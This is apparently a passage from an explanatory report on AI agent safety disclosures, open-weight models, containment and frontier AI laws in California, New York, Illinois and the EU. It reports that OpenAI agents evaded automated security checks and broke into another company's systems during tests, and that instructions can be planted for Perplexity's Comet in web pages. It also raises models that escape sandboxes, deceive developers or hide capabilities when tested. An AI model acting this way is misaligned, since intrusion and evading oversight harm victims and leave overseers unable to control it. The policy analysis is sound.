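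A developer may test a model carefully and still know little about the agent that uses it. Leon Staufer, who led the study, said in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from its model. The email agent in the opening example had the same model when it could only suggest folders as when it could send messages all night, so a test of the model alone would have given the same result both times.

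Perplexity's Comet, an agent built into a web browser, carries out tasks autonomously without giving the user an easy way to step in, yet there is little published evidence that it is safe. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of the agent, no outside testing and no documented sandbox, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. Security researchers had already found several ways to plant instructions for Comet in web pages or addresses.

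The figures measure what companies publish, and a company may have a sandbox without describing it. Publishing a lot doesn't guarantee safety either. Claude Code was the only agent for which the researchers could fill in all eight safety fields, yet Anthropic had the slowest discovery in the table of cases. Outsiders couldn't have learned from its product evaluations about an open connection in a partner's test.

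Hobby projects are nearly absent from the index. To be included, an agent had to attract many searches or GitHub stars, or come from a prominent or very valuable company. OpenClaw became famous a few weeks after the cut-off. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first edition, also found limited safety information. The second edition covers fewer agents and selects them differently, so comparing the counts can't show whether disclosure has improved.

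### When small projects can download a strong model

At the end of 2025, almost all the agents in the index, apart from some Chinese ones, ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Staufer warned that a safety problem in one of these models could spread to hundreds of agents. This concentration also helps, because when a laboratory fixes its model, everyone who uses it gets the fix.

Open-weight models remove that point of control, because anyone with suitable computers can download, run and change them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects open models to keep getting closer to the current frontier, although he thinks most of them compete on cost, control and speed (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). His expectation is reasonable, even though OpenAI sells closed models, and the company has also signed a letter supporting open weights.

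Suppose that in a year a hobbyist can download a model as capable as Astra was at its release. Today he would use Astra through OpenAI's API, where a monitor stops the task if it detects something dangerous, and OpenAI can close his account or replace the model overnight. None of these controls would apply to a copy on his own computer. Somebody may also have removed the copy's alignment training, or he may weaken it himself by fine-tuning the model on his emails.

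Hobby projects would then rely almost entirely on containment, the safeguard they have been slowest to adopt. A more capable model also needs better containment, and few hobbyists will test their containment with new attacks each time they change the model.

The delay before open models catch up gives people some time to prepare. Laboratories can publish what they have learned about isolation, and small projects can run everything in containers, as NanoClaw does. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has described a "defenders window", in which frontier models can help people repair important systems before strong attack capabilities are widely available. A local model also has a safety advantage, because it doesn't send its owner's private messages to another company.

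The time before hobbyists can download a much stronger model helps only if people use it, and hobbyists may not have adopted the methods that laboratories publish by then. OpenClaw had a sandbox in January 2026 but still left it off by default in September.

### Which projects the law reaches

The main American state laws cover frontier developers and almost no one else. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026).

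All three laws use the same two size thresholds. The first is 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. The second is annual revenue of more than $500 million, counting affiliated companies. Most of the duties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

| Law | Before development | At deployment | Models used only internally |
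|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No advance filing | Public report on the model | Framework must cover the risks, with regular summaries to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | Statement of ownership and contacts | Public report on the model | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Statement of ownership and contacts, from 2027 | Public report on the model | As in California, plus a yearly audit from 2028 |
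| EU AI Act | No filing under the duties described here | Safety duties for models with systemic risk | Uncertain |

A hobbyist is unlikely to reach the computing limit by accident. With eight processors that each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, he would need almost 1,000 years. Fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model doesn't bring him under California's law either. The definition of a frontier developer in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, depends on how much computing power he himself uses or intends to use. The law therefore doesn't treat Steinberger or a small firm that builds an agent on a rented model as a frontier developer.

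A start-up with revenue of $400 million that trained a model above the computing limit would have to publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not have to write a safety framework. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists this lighter treatment among the amendments that narrowed the bill. Legislators recognised the weakness of a size limit, and wrote in the law that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in future and require new legislation.

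A developer above both limits must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews them before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. The states don't prescribe the safeguards, so a developer that promised very little and kept its promise might comply.

Illinois adds a requirement for independent audits, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes is absent in both California and New York. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company and gets access to the unredacted documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to assess whether the developer has substantially complied and how good its internal controls are. An audit could reveal that a monitor in the developer's framework doesn't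 cover all the runs it should, but it would be less useful if the framework didn't commit the developer to covering those runs.

It is harder to tell which rules apply to internal models. In all three states, "deploy" means making a model available to somebody outside the company, but not giving it to a partner mainly for evaluation. An outside test like those at Irregular therefore doesn't trigger the public report. Developers must still manage catastrophic risks from "internal use" and send summaries of their assessments to the state, normally every three months. None of the three laws defines internal use. It clearly includes an employee writing code with an unreleased model, but a company could argue that it doesn't include a capability test or a training run.

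OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice, shows how much those rules leave open to interpretation. It applies to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework goes further in places, but it is the company's own policy.

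Reporting rules have a similar gap. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, but most kinds of incident count only if they involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. That means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in losses, and nothing like that happened at Hugging Face.

Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web, so the attack might qualify. But the law excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, and lawyers could dispute what a hacking test is designed to elicit.

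The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American limit. Developers of these models have safety duties regardless of their revenue, and they can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. However, the duties may not apply to a research model that its developer never puts on the market. The developer of a smaller model on the market could therefore have more safety duties under EU law than the developer of a stronger, unreleased model that has already broken into another company.

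### Should duties begin before development?

CFG argues that tests before release come too late for the most dangerous systems. A thief can copy a model that its developer has decided not to release, and Meta's LLaMA model leaked. A capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Some future agents may also keep learning as they work, leaving no finished model to test. CFG adds that competition tempts companies to remove safeguards, and cites Uber's self-driving car, which killed a pedestrian in 2018 after engineers had disabled an emergency brake. The events of 2026 strengthen the argument that tests before release come too late, because much of the harm came from models in tests, and some of those models were never meant for release.

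The main difficulty is deciding what a developer must prove about a model that doesn't exist yet. Even requiring a safety protocol before deployment, as the New York State Legislature's original bill did, proved contentious. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she agreed changes with the legislature. A guarantee about an untrained model's behaviour would be much harder to specify. Regulators who asked for one might get confident documents backed by little evidence, or stop useful research because nobody could write a convincing document.

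New York and Illinois require large developers to make a filing before they develop a frontier model. The statement required by the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* identifies the company's owners and the people the state can contact. It could help an official reach the right person after a model escaped its sandbox, but it would not show whether the sandbox had been closed.

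A rule requiring containment would be easier to write than one governing a model's behaviour. A regulator could require a large developer to do three things before a model's first run with tools: test that the sandbox has no route to the internet, connect a monitor and try the stop mechanism. An inspector could check these steps without predicting what the model will do. The rule would need updating as models found new ways out, and it would burden researchers who start many small experiments the most. It would also not cover capabilities that emerge in pretraining, before a model has any tools.

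The size limit would matter even more for such a duty. Lehane wants federal safety requirements to apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and to exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier. OpenAI benefits when start-ups can build freely on its models, but the exemption is also practical, because officials can't inspect every computer on which somebody might start an agent, as they can a few large laboratories. The exemption becomes harder to defend as downloadable models improve, because the cost of training a model is a poor guide to the damage someone can do with a finished copy.

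OpenAI also supports a narrower duty during development. If a model gets past another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or data, the developer would have to tell the victim promptly in writing. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants companies to have to publish the agents' traces as well, including the engineers' instructions. Neither duty would prevent a first break-in, but victims could change their passwords sooner, and developers would have a reason to monitor their tests, since they can't report an attack they haven't detected.
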